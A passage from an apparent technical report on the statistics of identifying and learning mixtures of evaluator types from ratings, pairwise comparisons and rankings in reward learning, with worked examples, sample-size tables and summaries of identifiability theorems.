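| C | Rejects | Approves | Rejects |
| D | Rejects | Rejects | Approves |

Half of the evaluators approve each special reply, and a quarter approve both replies in any given pair, as if their ratings were independent coin tosses. But an evaluator who gives the first two replies the same rating always approves the third. A system can exploit this pattern only after it has tried all three special replies in one episode, and nothing it sees before then helps it find them. With 100 possible replies at each step, there are a million combinations to search.

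Chen and Moitra construct populations of M types whose ratings look like coin tosses up to an order proportional to √M. Kwon and colleagues (2022) turn these into decision problems and prove that some of them require at least (SA)^Ω(√M) / ε² episodes, where Ω(√M) means at least a constant times √M. The bound holds only when ε is very small, below M^(−C√M) for some constant C. The true exponent is unknown between √M and 2M − 1, but no algorithm can solve every such problem in a number of episodes polynomial in M.

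The exponent is much smaller if each type either always approves or always rejects a given move. Each factor in the product argument can then be zero for at least half of the remaining types, instead of for only one type. Five factors are enough for the twenty types in two populations of ten, since the number of remaining types falls from 20 to 10, 5, 2, 1 and then 0. Kwon and colleagues prove that an exponent of order log M is sufficient in this case, although the bound also contains a factor of M^O(M).

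The theorem covers any approval rates that are multiples of 1/P, with an exponent of 2P log M. For ten types and P = 1, the exponent is about 7 with base-2 logarithms, compared with 19 in general. But if approval rates were multiples of one tenth, it would be about 66, and the general exponent of 19 would be smaller. The theorem is therefore little help with evaluators who often change their answers.

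### Populations with ten or more types

These bounds rule out a general method for learning ten types from long conversations, but some cases are easier. If users rate only three messages per conversation, d is 3 however many types there are. In general, the learner cannot tell all ten types apart in this case, but it can find a near-optimal policy for conversations of that length.

Surveys avoid the search for the right combination because the developer can ask each evaluator to rate every reply. Kwon and colleagues note that if the learner could see ratings of all moves at every step, a number of episodes polynomial in M would be enough, although the computation could still take exponential time. *Learning Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions using Spectral Decompositions* (Jain and Oh, 2013) gives a method that is polynomial in both data and computation and uses moments only up to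 order three. Methods of this kind work when no type's reward function is a weighted sum of the others. That condition is plausible for ten types with distinct tastes and a few hundred replies, but it fails for types that differ only in leniency, as in the example with twenty evenly spaced approval rates.

A developer might also ignore the rarest types. Chen and Moitra show that removing every type with a share below ε/M changes the distribution of answers by at most ε. With M = 10 types and ε = 0.05, the developer could drop types with shares below 0.5%. The model would still predict the population's answers well, but it would contain no reward function for the people in those types.

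### Choosing the number of types

Most of these results take the number of types, M, as given. Allman and colleagues state that they assume M is known and do not consider how to find it.

Data can show that M is too small, when no model with M types fits the moments, but not that it is too large, because splitting one type into two identical halves adds a type without changing the predictions. *Causal Discovery in Mixtures of Populations* (2023) notes that 2ⁿ types can reproduce any distribution of n yes/no answers, by giving each pattern of answers its own type. Eight types can therefore fit any data on three yes/no replies, so a good fit is not evidence that eight types exist.

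The learner can sensibly look for the smallest M that fits, and the covariance matrix gives a first indication. The types' departures from the average reward cancel out when weighted by their shares, so M types produce a matrix of rank at most M − 1 once the learner has filled in the diagonal. Three clearly non-zero eigenvalues point to at least four types, or to fewer types and a mood effect. The matrix can also miss a third type whose approval rates lie exactly halfway between those of the other two, because the rank is still one. Only higher moments can then reveal it.

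The theorem behind EM² allows the true and fitted models to have different numbers of types, M1 and M2, and requires their moments to agree up to order M1 + M2 − 1, or up to H if that is smaller. Suppose a developer is confident that there are no more than ten types and wants to use a model with three. If the model's moments match the data closely enough up to order 12, the best policy for the model is near-optimal for the real population, even if it has ten types. If conversations have only four ratings (H = 4), checking up to order four is enough.

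If people's values form a continuum, as the survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests, there is no true number of types, M. Larger datasets will then support more types, so the developer has to decide how much detail is worth the extra ratings.

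## When evaluators compare or rank instead of rating

Ratings mix people's tastes with their rating habits. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two users who agree on the order of three films, but one scores them 1, 4 and 7 out of 10 and the other 7, 8 and 9. Comparisons remove part of this problem. In the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same amount to every reply's reward doesn't change the probability that one reply is preferred to another. If leniency only adds such a constant, strict and lenient people with the same tastes count as one type. A good mood that raises all rewards equally also cancels out.

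Comparisons also change what we can learn from single anonymous answers. Yes/no ratings of m replies give only m averages, which cannot separate the types. Comparisons give a probability for every pair of replies, and the Bradley–Terry model constrains how these probabilities relate to one another.

### Why two types do not look like one

The log-odds of an event with probability P are log(P/(1 − P)). In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that an evaluator prefers reply a to reply b are r(a) − r(b), the difference between their rewards. For any three replies a, b and c, the log-odds of a over b, b over c and c over a sum to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once.

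A mixture of two types averages their probabilities, not their log-odds, so its loops generally do not add up to zero. Here is an example with invented rewards:

| Reply | Type 1 (60% of evaluators) | Type 2 (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 4 |
| c | 1 | 2 |

A random evaluator prefers a to b with probability 0.536, b to c with probability 0.514, and c to a with probability 0.514. These majority preferences form a cycle, even though each type's rewards are consistent. No single Bradley–Terry model can produce a cycle, because its majority preferences always follow the order of the rewards. The log-odds around this cycle add up to about 0.25.

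Most mixtures depart from zero by less. The size of each departure depends on both reward functions and on the type share, so the departures in many loops can reveal all three. The departures exist only because the logistic function is curved. If it were linear, the average of the two types' probabilities would equal the probability for the average reward, and the mixture would look like a single type.

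### Counting the items

With m items, each type has m rewards, one of which the learner can set to zero because of the free constant. Two types, plus the share of evaluators who belong to one of them, therefore give 2(m − 1) + 1 = 2m − 1 unknowns. The data supply one probability for each pair of items, or m(m − 1)/2 probabilities. Four items give 6 probabilities for 7 unknowns, so typically infinitely many populations fit. Five items give 10 probabilities for 9 unknowns, so five is the smallest number of items that could be enough.

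Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that five items are enough, except on a set of parameter values of measure zero. Outside that set, with five or more items and an unknown share, the equations have exactly two solutions, which differ only by swapping the labels of the two reward functions. The learner needs no linked feedback, whereas earlier methods for such mixtures relied on several comparisons from the same evaluator, on full rankings, or on a combination of pairwise and three-way choices.

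The same paper covers two other kinds of feedback. In three-item choice, an evaluator picks the best of three items. In the Plackett–Luce model, an evaluator ranks all of them. This table compares the smallest number of items that the count of unknowns allows with the number for which the paper proves generic identifiability:

| Feedback | Type share | Count allows | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | Known | 4 | 5 |
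| Pairwise comparisons | Unknown | 5 | 5 |
| Choices among three | Known | 4 | 4 |
| Choices among three | Unknown | 4 | 4 |
| Full rankings | Known | 3 | 3 |
| Full rankings | Unknown | 3 | 4 |

For pairwise comparisons with a known share, the paper gives the proof only for a 70/30 split. Other splits need their own check by the same procedure.

### How the proof works

The proof replaces each reward r with a positive weight e^r, so the probability that an evaluator prefers a to b is a's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. Multiplying out the denominators gives a system of polynomial equations in which the unknowns are the weights and the share, and the observed probabilities determine the coefficients. The proof then has to establish how many solutions such a system typically has.

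The label swap guarantees at least two solutions. Zhang and colleagues use a result from algebraic geometry to show that there are typically no more. The number of solutions, counted suitably, can rise at special parameter values but cannot fall, as long as no solution escapes to infinity. One well-chosen example with exactly two solutions therefore shows that two is typical.

The example must avoid bad values, at which the number of solutions changes. For instance, the equation (1 − tx)x = 0 has two solutions for every t except t = 0, where it has only one, because the second solution, x = 1/t, goes to infinity as t approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues use computer algebra to list the bad values and choose an example that avoids them, with weights (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) for one type, (1, 8, 9, 3, 2) for the other, and a share of 0.3. They also use it to confirm that this example has exactly two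 solutions, including complex ones.

Once the learner knows the weights of the first five items, adding a sixth is easier because only the two types' weights for the new item are unknown. Each comparison with an old item gives an equation that contains these two weights and their product. The learner can use one equation to eliminate the product from two others, which then form a linear system that almost always has one solution. The learner can add further items in the same way.

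The proof of the theorem for unknown shares can exclude w = 1/2 because populations with exactly equal shares have measure zero among all populations. The theorem therefore does not establish whether two typical, equally common types are identifiable from comparisons. This gap matters for the methods that Kwon and colleagues developed for equally common types.

### Rankings as linked feedback

In the Plackett–Luce model, an evaluator builds a ranking from the top, choosing each item from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. With two items, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With more items, one ranking contains several choices by the same evaluator, so it is a form of linked feedback even when nobody records who gave it.

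Rankings of three items are still not always enough. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, show how to construct different populations that produce the same rankings. Their recipe gives the following pair, in which every evaluator has equal rewards for replies y and z:

| Population | One type | The other type |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% of evaluators, who rank x first with probability 0.4 | 30%, who rank x first with probability 0.8 |
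| B | 20% of evaluators, who rank x first with probability 0.2 | 80%, who rank x first with probability 0.6 |

In both populations, x comes first in 52% of rankings, second in 29.3% and third in 18.7%. Since y and z are interchangeable, these figures determine how often each ranking occurs. The two populations therefore have the same distribution of rankings, even though the strongest supporters of x are a minority in population A and a large majority in population B.

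Zhao and colleagues prove that full rankings of four or more items identify any two distinct types and their shares. The result has no exceptions, so it is stronger than generic identifiability. It covers even two equally common types with exactly opposite rewards, whose combined pairwise comparisons split evenly for every pair of items.

The paper proves that with k types and 2k − 1 or fewer items, there are always some populations that cannot be identified. Generic identifiability, meaning identifiability in almost every case, needs far fewer items. It holds for m ≥ 6 items whenever k ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!. Ten items are therefore generically enough for up to 4! = 24 types, while ruling out all exceptions for ten types would take at least 20 items. Zhao and colleagues apply these results to an earlier analysis that found four voting blocs in an Irish election with five candidates. The generic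 theorem does not cover four types and five items, so a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well.

### Partial rankings and single choices

People rarely rank every reply. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) examines which kinds of incomplete feedback are enough to separate the types. If evaluators only compare, rank or choose among two or three replies at a time, some mixtures of two types can't be identified, however many replies there are. For example, we can add any number of replies with the same weight as y and z to populations A and B, and rankings of three replies at a time will still be the same in both.

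With at least four items, Zhao and Xia prove that each of these kinds of data identifies two types without exceptions:

- every evaluator's top three, in order;
- the top two, in order, together with comparisons of all pairs;
- single choices from all sets of two, three and four items;
- complete rankings of all sets of four items.

The third entry is surprising, because each evaluator may give only one anonymous answer. The proof reconstructs rankings from differences between choice frequencies. Someone who picks b from the set {b, c, d} ranks either b first among all four items, or a first and b second. If 40% of evaluators pick b from {b, c, d} and 30% pick it from {a, b, c, d}, then 10% must rank a first and b second. This assumes people choose from a smaller set as if they had ranked the larger one and crossed out the missing item.

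Zhao and Xia suggest saving computation by dividing a long list into groups of four that all share one item. This works when the two types' shares differ, since the learner can match the larger type in one group with the larger type in the next. If the shares are equal, the method leaves the same ambiguity as the separate ratings of grief and politics, because one shared item only sets the scale of the weights. A second shared item would resolve the ambiguity if the types compare the two shared items differently.

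Both papers estimate the types by searching for parameters whose predicted frequencies of selected events, such as "a first, b second", are closest to the observed frequencies. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, this approach was much faster than a likelihood-based expectation–maximisation method and about as accurate.

### One choice among three replies

All these results assume a fixed number of types. Chidambaram and colleagues instead allow any distribution of preferences, including a continuum, but they assume that rewards are linear in known features, with weights β that vary from person to person. They aim to recover the whole distribution of β when each evaluator makes a single choice.

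Separating the two reward functions is impossible in general if evaluators choose between only two replies. The example of equally common β and −β evaluators proves this, because their opposite preferences cancel out. A choice among three replies can be enough. Suppose the three replies have rewards s, 0 and −s for one type and −s, 0 and s for the other. The two types disagree about the best reply, but both choose the middle one with probability 1/(e^s + 1 + e^(−s)), which is 33% if s = 0, 24% if s = 1 and 12% if s = 2. The share of evaluators who choose the middle reply therefore shows how strongly the two types disagree.

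Fox, Kim and colleagues proved the general theorem in econometrics in 2012. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it, one choice per evaluator identifies the distribution of β if four conditions hold.

The first condition limits extreme preferences. Let M(l) be the average of the l-th power of the length of β. All these averages must be finite, and the sum of M(l)^(−1/l) over l = 1, 2, 3 and so on must be infinite, so that the averages determine the distribution. Any finite number of types satisfies this, because if no β is longer than B, every term in the sum is at least 1/B. Normal and exponential distributions also qualify, but some heavier-tailed distributions, such as the lognormal, do not. This is probably the least worrying condition for language-model feedback.

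A more demanding requirement is that the features of the replies vary freely over an open set that includes zero. The learner must see small changes in every direction, including changes in one feature while the others stay the same. Chidambaram and colleagues interpret this as requiring enough variation in qualities such as helpfulness, harmfulness and coherence. That seems achievable for a few broad qualities, but they also expect realistic reward models to need very many features, and replies written by one language model may vary together. If longer replies are always more polite, the data cannot separate people who value length from people who value politeness. No finite set of replies fills an open set, so real data can only approximate this condition.

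The features must also be independent of β, meaning that an evaluator's type does not influence which prompts and replies they see. Survey designers can ensure this by assigning prompts and replies at random. Independence is implausible for a deployed chatbot, because users write their own prompts, and even less plausible if the system adapts its replies to each user.

The last condition is that evaluators choose among at least three replies. A developer can easily meet this condition when collecting new data, but the usual datasets of pairwise comparisons don't meet it.

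Chidambaram and colleagues also describe a method that keeps pairwise comparisons. With enough varied comparisons from one person, the learner can estimate that person's β directly. Each person must make more comparisons as the number of features grows, so the method is practical only for simple reward models.

### How the positive and negative results fit together

Zhang and colleagues prove that pairwise comparisons almost always identify two types. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that pairwise comparisons do not identify every distribution of preferences, a claim that needs only one counterexample. The two results are compatible because the first covers only populations with two types and allows exceptions of measure zero.

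The exceptions include an equal split between β and −β. Zhang and colleagues give a version in which comparisons don't even reveal how the two types disagree. In one population, the first type likes items 1 and 2, and the second type dislikes both just as strongly. In another, each type likes one of these items and dislikes the other. Every comparison is equally likely to go either way in both populations.

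Exactly opposite types can be impossible to identify even when their shares are unequal. In the earlier example with 60% β and 40% −β evaluators, a random evaluator prefers a to b with probability 0.4 + 0.2 · σ(t), where t is the reward difference for the β type. The same formula describes a population in which 20% of evaluators have weights β and 80% are indifferent, since the indifferent people contribute 0.8 × ½ = 0.4. Both populations have two types, and no number of single pairwise comparisons can tell the two populations apart. Exact opposites are still exceptional. With five items, they have five free parameters (four reward differences and a share), while two types in general have nine, so exact opposites have measure zero among two-type populations.

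Ambiguity can become the normal case when preferences form a continuum. A β evaluator and a −β evaluator are, on average, equally likely to choose either option in any comparison, so the learner can't distinguish such pairs from indifferent evaluators. A population of two types typically contains no such pairs, but a bell-shaped distribution centred near indifference contains many. The single-peaked scores in the five-country survey described earlier make this a practical concern, although they measure general values rather than the weights β.

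The three-option theorem is also compatible with Zhao and Xia, who find exceptions whenever evaluators choose among at most three items. The exceptions in their proof are populations like A and B, in which every evaluator has exactly equal rewards for all items but one. If rewards are linear and the features vary freely, only someone indifferent to everything could have such rewards, so the theorem's second condition rules these cases out.

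### Weak signals and wrong choice models

Generic identifiability says nothing about how much data a learner needs. Zhang and colleagues assume that the probabilities are known exactly and leave efficient learning to later work. The loop of replies a, b and c shows how faint the evidence can be. This table gives the number of comparisons per pair at which the loop's departure from zero reaches two standard errors:

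| Rewards | Sum of log-odds | Comparisons per pair |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.252 | 750 |
| Halved | 0.097 | 5,100 |
| Divided by four | 0.018 | 155,000 |

The amount of data needed rises so fast as rewards shrink because the logistic function is almost straight near zero. When rewards are small, each halving divides the departure from a single Bradley–Terry model by about eight and multiplies the data needed to detect it by about 64. Even that much data would only show that one Bradley–Terry model does not fit, and estimating two reward functions and the share of feedback from each takes more.

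Data can also depart from the choice model because the model is wrong, rather than because there are different types of evaluators. Suppose all evaluators share one reward function, but their errors follow a normal distribution instead of a logistic one. If three replies have rewards spaced one standard deviation of the comparison error apart, the sum is −0.42, which is further from zero than in the two-type example. Using more items makes a wrong choice model easier to detect, because five items leave only one spare equation for testing the two-type model, while ten leave 26.

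Some errors pass every such test. If everyone shares one reward function but 10% of clicks are random, the comparisons look the same as if 10% of evaluators were indifferent, or as if 5% wanted exactly the opposite of what the other 95% want. A developer who accepted the last explanation would mistake careless clicks for a small minority with opposite preferences. Asking the same people again could reveal the difference, since this kind of carelessness does not persist from one answer to the next.

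Choices among three replies can also mislead the learner. Suppose evaluators are indifferent between a faith-based and a secular reply, and the developer adds a second secular reply that is almost a copy of the first. The model predicts that each reply will get a third of the choices. Real people might first choose between faith-based and secular comfort and then pick a version, which would give 50%, 25% and 25%. Two equally common types of evaluator would produce the same figures if one always wanted the faith-based reply and the other always wanted a secular one. Comparing pairs of replies would not distinguish the two cases, because every pair splits evenly in both. The learner would infer a deep division over religion in a population that has no preference either way.

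## How recovery fails as the types grow alike

The covariance method recovers both reward functions if the learner knows the covariances exactly. With a limited sample, it works poorly when the two types approve replies at similar rates. The covariance of two ratings is the product of two half-differences. If both have size δ, the learner has to detect a signal of size δ², so halving δ makes the signal a quarter as large.

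### How many evaluators it takes to detect two types

Suppose that the two types are equally common and the average approval rate of both replies is close to one half. If the learner subtracts the average from each rating, the product of an evaluator's two results is always about +0.25 or −0.25. The mean of n such products has a standard error of about 0.25/√n. The covariance therefore reaches two standard errors when

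δ² = 2 × 0.25/√n, which gives n = 1/(4δ⁴).

If each rating were labeled by type, the learner could compare the two groups' approval rates directly. The gap between them is 2δ and its standard error is about 1/√n, so n = 1/δ² ratings would be enough.

| δ | Approval rates of the two types | Covariance | Linked pairs needed | Labelled ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.09 | 31 | 11 |
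| 0.1 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.01 | 2,500 | 100 |
| 0.03 | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.0009 | 309,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.0001 | 25 million | 10,000 |

A small pilot study is enough to detect types that differ by 60 percentage points. Most surveys can't detect a two-point difference, although 10,000 labelled ratings would reveal it.

Two standard errors is a lenient threshold, because a true covariance of exactly that size would pass the test only about half the time. Raising the chance to 98% takes four times as many pairs. Detection is easier for replies that nearly everyone approves, since their ratings vary less. With δ = 0.05, reaching two standard errors takes about 5,200 pairs when average approval is 90%, compared with 40,000 when it is 50%.

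### From detecting the types to measuring them

A learner that has detected two types may still estimate the distance between them poorly. In the simplest case, each evaluator answers the same question twice. The covariance of the two answers is the squared half-difference between the types, so the learner takes its square root to estimate the half-difference. With 10,000 evaluators, two standard errors of the covariance are about 0.005. If the true half-difference is 0.3, an error of that size moves the covariance from 0.09 to 0.095 and the estimated half-difference from 0.300 to 0.308. If the types agree completely, the same error moves the covariance from 0 to 0.005 and the estimated half-difference from 0 to 0.071.

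With n evaluators, the error in the half-difference is about √(0.5/√n) in the worst case. This error shrinks as n^(−1/4), while the error of an ordinary average shrinks as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes 16 times as many evaluators instead of four. To measure every possible half-difference to within ε, the learner needs about 1/(4ε⁴) evaluators, or 1.6 million for ε = 0.02. Kwon and colleagues (2022) state that 1/ε⁴ is the best possible rate for recovering a model with two types.

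The exponent depends on which moment the learner must use. When the type share is also unknown, recovery relies on the third moment, which shrinks as δ³, so the number of evaluators needed grows as 1/δ⁶. Hardt and Price (2014), in *Tight Bounds for Learning a Mixture of Two Gaussians*, study a harder case, where each observation comes from one of two bell curves with unknown means and variances. One of their examples is estimating the average heights of men and women from data that do not record sex. Recovery there can require the sixth moment, and the number of observations needed then grows as 1/ε¹². *Recovery of Sparse Signals from a Mixture of Linear Samples* (2020) notes that if the two curves are equally common and have the same known variance, the mean and variance of the data are enough. The exponent is then four instead of twelve, the same as for two equally common types of evaluator.

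### Lower bounds for every method

A better algorithm cannot remove the need for this many samples. Hardt and Price prove this for bell curves by constructing two mixtures whose means, variances and shares all differ clearly, but whose data look almost the same. No statistical test can reliably tell the two mixtures apart with fewer samples than the twelfth-power rate requires.

Their results also show that fewer samples are needed as the types move apart. Let σ be the standard deviation of all the data, and let the gap be the distance between the two means. When the gap is at least a fixed fraction of σ, 1/ε² samples are enough, the same rate as with labelled data. When it is smaller, the learner first needs about (σ/gap)¹² samples to separate the two curves. Ignoring constants, this is about 4,100 samples for a gap of σ/2 and 17 million for a gap of σ/4. After that, greater accuracy again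 takes only 1/ε² samples. With too few samples to separate the curves, the algorithm does no worse than fitting a single curve.

Chen, Yi and Caramanis (2013), in *A Convex Formulation for Mixed Regression with Two Components*, prove matching upper and lower bounds for a model closer to reward learning. Each observation is a number, such as an evaluator's score for a reply, equal to a weighted sum of the reply's features plus noise. Half of the observations use one list of weights and half use the other. One score per evaluator is enough because the noise has the same known variance for every reply, so any extra spread in the scores reveals disagreement. Yes/no ratings need linked pairs because their average already determines their spread. The algorithm ends with the same eigenvector step as the covariance method.

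Let d be the number of features, σ the standard deviation of the noise and s the combined size of the two lists of weights, which must differ by at least half of s. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the best possible error has three phases. The last column gives examples with 50 features, 5,000 scores and σ = 1:

| Size of the weights | Best possible error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s above σ | σ · √(d/n) | 0.10 for s = 2 |
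| s between σ · (d/n)^(1/4) and σ | (σ²/s) · √(d/n) | 0.20 for s = 0.5 |
| s below σ · (d/n)^(1/4) | σ · (d/n)^(1/4) | 0.32 for s = 0.2 |

In the first phase, the missing labels do not change the rate. In the last phase, the error is larger than the weights, so we can learn almost nothing from the estimates about how the types differ. Leaving that phase takes roughly 31,000 scores for weights of size 0.2 and 500,000 for weights of size 0.1, because the number of scores needed grows with the inverse fourth power of the weight size.

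These are worst-case bounds, so the types may be easier to separate in a particular population. The bounds also assume that the model is correct. A mood effect or a slightly wrong noise level can easily produce a covariance of 0.0009, and collecting 309,000 pairs would only make the estimate of that false covariance more precise.

### Dividing by a small covariance

A strongly divisive reply can also be hard to measure if evaluators rate it only alongside replies on which the types nearly agree, because the three-item formula for x1 then divides by a very small covariance, u23.

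Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, analyse this problem for crowd workers who label items. Their model corresponds to the two-type model in the same way as the earlier one for classifiers, with equal shares and average approval rates of one half. Their hardest case compares two populations like these:

| | Half-difference of x1 | of x2 | of x3 | u12 and u13 | u23 |
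|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| Second population | 0.40 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.025 | 0.0039 |

In the first population, type 1 always approves x1 and type 2 never does. In the second, type 1 approves it 90% of the time and type 2 approves it 10% of the time. Only u23 distinguishes the populations. It differs by 0.0014, and the learner needs about 126,000 evaluators before that difference reaches two standard errors.

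With 10,000 evaluators, the standard error of u23 is 0.0025, as large as its true value in the first population. An estimate of 0.0075 would give x1 a half-difference of 0.29. An estimate of 0.001 would give 0.79, which is impossible because half-differences cannot exceed 0.5. A negative estimate would contradict the signs of the other two covariances.

Bonald and Combes prove that the number of evaluators must grow as 1/(a⁴ε²) for any method, where a² is proportional to the largest covariance the learner can divide by. Their algorithm achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor. For each reply, it searches all pairs of other replies and divides by the covariance furthest from zero.

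A developer can therefore recover the reward functions with fewer evaluators by choosing replies with larger half-differences. Adding two replies with half-differences of 0.3 would let the developer divide by a covariance of 0.09, which is 36 times as large as 0.0025. Missing ratings increase the number of evaluators needed. If each evaluator rates any given reply with probability 20%, only 4% of evaluators rate both replies in a pair, so the developer needs 25 times as many evaluators.

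### Small minorities

A type can also be hard to recover because few evaluators belong to it. With unequal shares, the covariance is w(1 − w) times the product of the full differences between the types. The table assumes that the types differ by 0.4 on both replies and that the average approval rate is one half:

| Share of the smaller type | Covariance | Linked pairs needed | Minority evaluators among them |
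|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.040 | 156 | 78 |
| 20% | 0.026 | 380 | 76 |
| 5% | 0.0076 | 4,300 | 220 |
| 1% | 0.0016 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

When a type's share w is small, the number of pairs needed grows as 1/w², so a type that is five times rarer requires about 25 times as many. Recruiting the same number of minority evaluators is not enough, because the majority's ratings add noise that obscures theirs.

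The errors also differ in size between the two types. With a 5% minority, a learner that reports only the average rewards is off by 0.02 for the majority and 0.38 for the minority. Chen, Yi and Caramanis make a similar point about regression, where a single set of weights explains almost all the data as one group's share approaches zero.

Gordon and colleagues give an algorithm for mixtures of any number of types. The number of samples it needs grows as a fixed power of one over the smallest share, and as a power of one over the minimum difference between types, with an exponent that rises with the number of types. The guarantee requires every two types to differ by at least this minimum on each reply the algorithm uses, so replies on which two types agree do not count.

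### Why a good policy needs less data

A developer who only wants a policy with high average approval often needs much less data. If the types are too alike to separate, treating them as one lowers average approval only slightly.

Suppose the system sends reply x first and then chooses between y and z. Every reply has an average approval rate of ½, and the half-differences are δ for x and y and −δ for z. An evaluator who approves x will approve y with probability ½ + 2δ², and one who rejects x will approve z with the same probability. Using the first rating to choose the second reply therefore yields 2δ² more approvals per conversation than ignoring it. The gain is 0.18 when δ = 0.3, 0.02 when δ = 0.1, and 0.0018 when δ = 0.03.

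This gain is twice the covariance, so the learner needs only the covariance, not its square root. Suppose the developer can accept a loss of 0.02 approvals per conversation. With 10,000 linked pairs, the learner can estimate the covariance to within about 0.005. If the confidence interval excludes zero, the learner can tell which second reply to choose. If it includes zero, the true covariance is at most about 0.01, and ignoring the first rating loses at most 0.02 approvals per conversation. Recovering the half-differences to within 0.02 could take 1.6 million pairs.

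The 1/ε² bound of Kwon and colleagues (2022) holds even when the types are almost identical, because their proof doesn't depend on accurate half-differences.

*Faster and Sample Near-Optimal Algorithms for Proper Learning Mixtures of Gaussians* (2013) similarly shows that about 1/ε² samples are enough to learn the overall distribution of a mixture of two bell curves, however close the curves are. Hardt and Price consider this easier goal less useful, because people often fit a mixture to learn about its components. It is also less useful to a developer who wants to know what each group of evaluators values.

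### When the cheaper guarantee is not enough

An average over conversations gives little weight to rare topics. Suppose a topic comes up in one conversation in 1,000, and the system always answers it in a way that a minority rejects. This lowers average approval by at most 0.001 per conversation, so a policy within 0.01 of the best possible can make the mistake every time. The topic might be a rare illness on which bad advice does serious harm, but a yes/no rating records that harm the same way as mild annoyance. Collecting 10,000 conversations on this topic through ordinary use would take about 10 million conversations in total, but a developer could collect them sooner by asking evaluators about the topic directly.

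The guarantee also applies only to the setting in which the learner collected its data. In the example with x, y and z, adapting to types with δ = 0.05 gains only 0.005 approvals per two-message conversation, so a developer could reasonably ignore the types. If the developer later adds a long-term memory, the system eventually learns each user's type, and sending every user the reply that their type prefers gains 0.05 approvals per message. This gain is proportional to δ instead of δ², so a difference that hardly mattered in short conversations now matters much more. To choose those replies, the developer would need the correct reward functions, and a model chosen only to predict short conversations may have them wrong.

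### Pooling ratings of many replies

Collecting more ratings from each evaluator can greatly reduce the number of evaluators needed. An evaluator who rates m replies supplies m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and a single eigenvector calculation combines all the pairs.

Statisticians study this calculation in the spiked covariance model, in which the data vary equally in all directions except one, where they vary more. To put ratings in this form, code an approval as +1 and a rejection as −1. If all average approval rates are one half and all half-differences have size δ, the variance is about 1 in most directions. Along the pattern of half-differences it is about

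λ = 1 + 4mδ².

Adding replies raises λ, but it also gives the learner more half-differences to estimate. *Sparse PCA* (2024) describes the resulting threshold, which statisticians call the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. For large m and n, the leading eigenvector carries information about the true pattern only if λ exceeds 1 + √(m/n). Below that value, it is essentially at a right angle to the true pattern. For ratings, this means that the number of evaluators must exceed

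n = 1/(16mδ⁴).

With δ = 0.03, the threshold is about 7,700 evaluators if each rates 10 replies and 770 if each rates 100. Detecting the covariance of a single pair took 309,000. The threshold still grows as 1/δ⁴, but doubling the number of replies each evaluator rates halves the number of evaluators needed.

*High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of the eigenvector above the threshold. Writing γ for m/n, the squared overlap between the estimated and true patterns approaches

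(1 − γ/(λ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(λ − 1)),

where 1 means a perfect match. The formula assumes bell-curve data, so it is only an approximation for yes/no ratings. For 100 replies and δ = 0.03, it gives these overlaps (before squaring):

| Evaluators | Overlap with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.42 |
| 2,000 | 0.73 |
| 5,000 | 0.90 |
| 20,000 | 0.97 |

Below the threshold, the software still returns an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue can look like evidence of two types. If 500 people with identical tastes each rated 100 replies, the largest eigenvalue would be about 2.1 instead of 1, just by chance. A learner that treated this excess as real would report two types with half-differences of about 0.05 on a typical reply. Before concluding that there are types, it should compare the largest eigenvalue with the value expected by chance.

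*Sparse PCA* adds that below the threshold no method can do better if the true pattern is equally likely to point in any direction. A learner that knows more about the pattern may succeed with less data. For instance, if the types disagree on only a few replies, the learner can first look for those replies and ignore the rest. *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* describes a procedure of this kind, which selects a smaller set of variables and then computes the eigenvector.

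### Sorting evaluators by type

If each evaluator gives enough ratings, the learner can work out each evaluator's type and then treat the data as labelled by type. Bonald and Combes show that, when the reward functions are known, the most accurate way to infer an evaluator's type is a weighted vote. Each rating's weight is the logarithm of the factor by which it changes the odds that the evaluator is type 1, so ratings of replies that the two types rate most differently count most.

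If all half-differences have size δ, sorting 99% of evaluators correctly takes about 12 ratings per person for δ = 0.3, 130 for δ = 0.1 and 1,500 for δ = 0.03. The number grows only as 1/δ² because the learner is now testing each person against two known patterns. But the learner needs that many ratings from every evaluator, and few people will rate 1,500 replies.

Pooling ratings across evaluators can reveal how the two reward functions differ even when each person has given too few ratings to be sorted reliably by type. With 100 ratings per person and δ = 0.03, even a learner that knew both reward functions would put about 27% of evaluators in the wrong group. Yet 5,000 such evaluators are enough to recover the pattern of half-differences with an overlap of 0.90. A method that assigns each person to only one type and then averages within the groups would include the misassigned evaluators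 in those averages, which would distort the estimates of both reward functions.

In sequential problems, the length of an episode limits how many ratings the system gets from one person. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, ask how long episodes must be when every two types differ by at least g in every situation. Their types differ in how the conversation moves from state to state, but hidden differences in approval also fit if the state includes the latest rating. In that case, g is a lower bound on the gap between approval rates, which is twice the half-difference. They prove that learning L types with a number of episodes polynomial in the size of the problem requires episodes of about

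log(L/ε)/g²

steps. This is also roughly the length at which the history of an episode reveals the type with an error probability of at most ε. Their algorithm needs episodes only slightly longer, of about log(LS/(εg))/g² steps, where S is the number of states.

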